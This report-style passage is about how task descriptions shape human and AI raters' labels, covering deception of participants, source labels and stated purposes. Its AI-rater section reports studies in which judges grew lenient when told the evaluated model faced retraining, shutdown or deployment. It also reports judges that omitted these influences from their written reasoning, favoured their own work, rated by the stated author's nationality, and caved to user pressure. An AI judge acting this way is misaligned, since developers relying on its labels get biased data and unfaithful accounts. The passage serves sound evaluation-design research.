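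Researchers disagree about whether they may deceive participants. According to Collins, experimental economists effectively ban deception, psychologists allow it with safeguards such as debriefing, and researchers who study how people use AI do it often. Many experiments on source labels relied on deception, and so did Wu's study of swapped choices. Wu's participants gave general consent beforehand. Afterward, they read an explanation and could withdraw their data, but none did.

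Collins gives practical reasons for avoiding deception. People who suspect they are being deceived behave differently. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, for instance, suspicious participants went along with the group less often. Participants who learn that one researcher lied may also distrust the next. This could be an especially serious problem for a company that employs the same raters for months and needs them to believe every new set of instructions.

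A technically true statement can also mislead. Collins discusses a 2019 experiment in which researchers told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm. The algorithm only averaged other people's estimates, but most readers would have imagined something more sophisticated.

A company can test most parts of a description without lying to raters. To test the effect of the stated purpose, it can tell one group that their labels are for training and another that theirs are for evaluation, then use the labels that way. To test source labels, it can tell half the raters the true source and tell the rest nothing about it. To test beliefs about ability, it can give half of them the agent's measured success rate. These tests can't show how raters would treat AI text labeled as human-written, but a company seldom needs to know that.

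Raters can also consent to being given incomplete information. The company might tell them at the start that it is comparing several versions of the instructions and will explain the differences afterward. It should still disclose the risks of the work beforehand, because someone who agrees to compare travel advice hasn't agreed to read hours of messages about self-harm.

Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2025) point out in *Locating Risk* that research has focused far more on such risks than on how requesters communicate them. Common documentation formats focus on the model and how the dataset was created. A warning may change who accepts the work, and therefore the labels, so the requester should record it with the rest of the description.

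### Using AI raters instead

AI raters make descriptions much easier to test, because a model can judge the same pair under two descriptions with no memory of the first. These tests show that AI raters are sensitive to descriptions too, even though they don't worry about losing their jobs.

Some of the apparent effect of changing a task description is noise. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 coding and math prompts under eight sets of instructions. Repeating the default instructions changed the outcome (a win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of prompts, although the overall score moved by about one point. To isolate the effect of new instructions, Yorke took the rate at which outcomes changed between the old and new versions and subtracted the average rate at which they changed when each version was repeated.

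| Change to the default instructions | Outcomes that changed | Excess over repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the task as coding assistance | 23.3% | 3.8 points |
| Put accuracy first | 26.9% | 6.7 points |
| Give the verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 28.2 points |

The coding description was true for 253 of the prompts and false for the 247 math prompts, and its small effect came mostly from the math prompts. Asking for only a verdict had a much larger effect, mostly because the model declared more ties, but this change also removed several other instructions. Putting accuracy first hardly changed the overall score. A developer who used the verdicts as training labels would have trained on different data, even though one who only wanted to rank the two models would have noticed no difference.

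Other studies differ on how much wording matters. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), restructuring a prompt's clauses without changing its meaning shifted labels by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other phrasings, but substituting synonyms made no significant difference. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), a small change to the prompt moved about 30% of scores by one point, but the scores agreed with human ratings about as well as before.

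The stated purpose of a rating task can also affect the ratings. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some prompts included a sentence stating one of three consequences for the model under evaluation: retraining if scores were low, permanent shutdown if scores were low, or deployment to millions of users if scores were high. The judges mostly became more lenient. The largest change was in a version of DeepSeek-R1, which called 33.1% of subtly harmful responses unsafe under neutral instructions but 23.3% after reading about deployment.

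The evidence for general leniency is weaker than the researchers suggest. They count 58 of 72 comparisons as lenient, but this includes those with no change. The three added sentences also share one neutral baseline, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all three look lenient. Still, the AI raters' apparent leniency is the opposite of what happened with people, who became stricter when they knew they were training an AI. A requester therefore shouldn't use AI raters to predict how a new description will affect human ones.

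An AI rater's explanation may not reveal such an influence. Gupta and colleagues searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for keywords and found no mention of the stated consequences. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) cites a similar finding that AI judges preferred responses labeled as written by an expert or a human but didn't mention the label in their justifications.

*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) tested whether source labels change language models' ratings. Four models rated how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 contested topics, under ten descriptions of the source, giving 192,000 ratings. With no source, average agreement was above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models.

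DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, had the largest drop, at 6.2 points overall and 24.4 points on international relations. It scored one statement in favor of Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle, so the score reflected whether the statement suited its supposed author as well as whether it was right.

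Labels that attribute work to the judge itself have inconsistent effects. Three of the four models Germani and Spitale tested agreed less with statements that the prompt attributed to the model itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with ten newer models. Each model scored sets of 20 story ingredients, so writing style couldn't reveal who had chosen them. Sets labelled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 out of 7 and sets labelled "another language model" about 4.5, regardless of the true source.

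*Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that a Claude judge favored texts with a rival company's label while a Gemini judge penalized them. Both effects varied widely between documents, so no single correction would work for every judge. A press release on the science news service idw advises users to run the same question with and without the source and compare the results, but for labeling it is simpler to leave the source out.

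Wu tested whether AI raters stand by their choices. Fifteen models compared 200 pairs of replies and explained their choices. Wu then sent a follow-up message calmly thanking them for preferring the other reply. Nine models almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. All the models could still see their earlier reasoning, which made the mistake easier to spot. When the first answer contained only a choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Three other models also accepted the mistake significantly more often, but six still caught it nearly every time.

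Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the follow-up message said that the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the median model switched to it 91.4% of the time. The message could reasonably be read as an instruction, and ordinary labeling doesn't involve one like it. But a requester who includes a preferred answer in the prompt will probably get that answer back.

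Many of the models in these experiments are no longer current, so requesters should test the model they plan to use and repeat the test when they replace it. *LLJ Cards* (2026) provides a checklist for documenting an AI judge, including the role, instructions and criteria in its prompt, the model's version and the date of access.

AI raters may also pass on the effects of older task descriptions. If a model learned from people whose instructions favored caution, it may favor caution when it judges other models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a bias could spread this way with no human rater involved. Their planned pilot would include Tulu 3, a possible case because GPT-4o supplied preference labels for it.

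AI raters also can't fill every role that people can. In Constitutional AI, a model judges answers by written principles. Coyne regards the designers' choice of those principles as an extension of their own judgment. Applying the principles doesn't give the model the standing of a representative public panel. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a representative group of people chooses the principles and the model applies them.

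AI raters can also help a requester decide which cases people should judge. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that human experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where AI models agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models disagreed. A requester could have several models label a large set of pairs, then send people the pairs on which the models disagree. The task description is likely to matter most on these pairs, so they suit a split-ballot test, although the result would overstate the average effect on the whole dataset.
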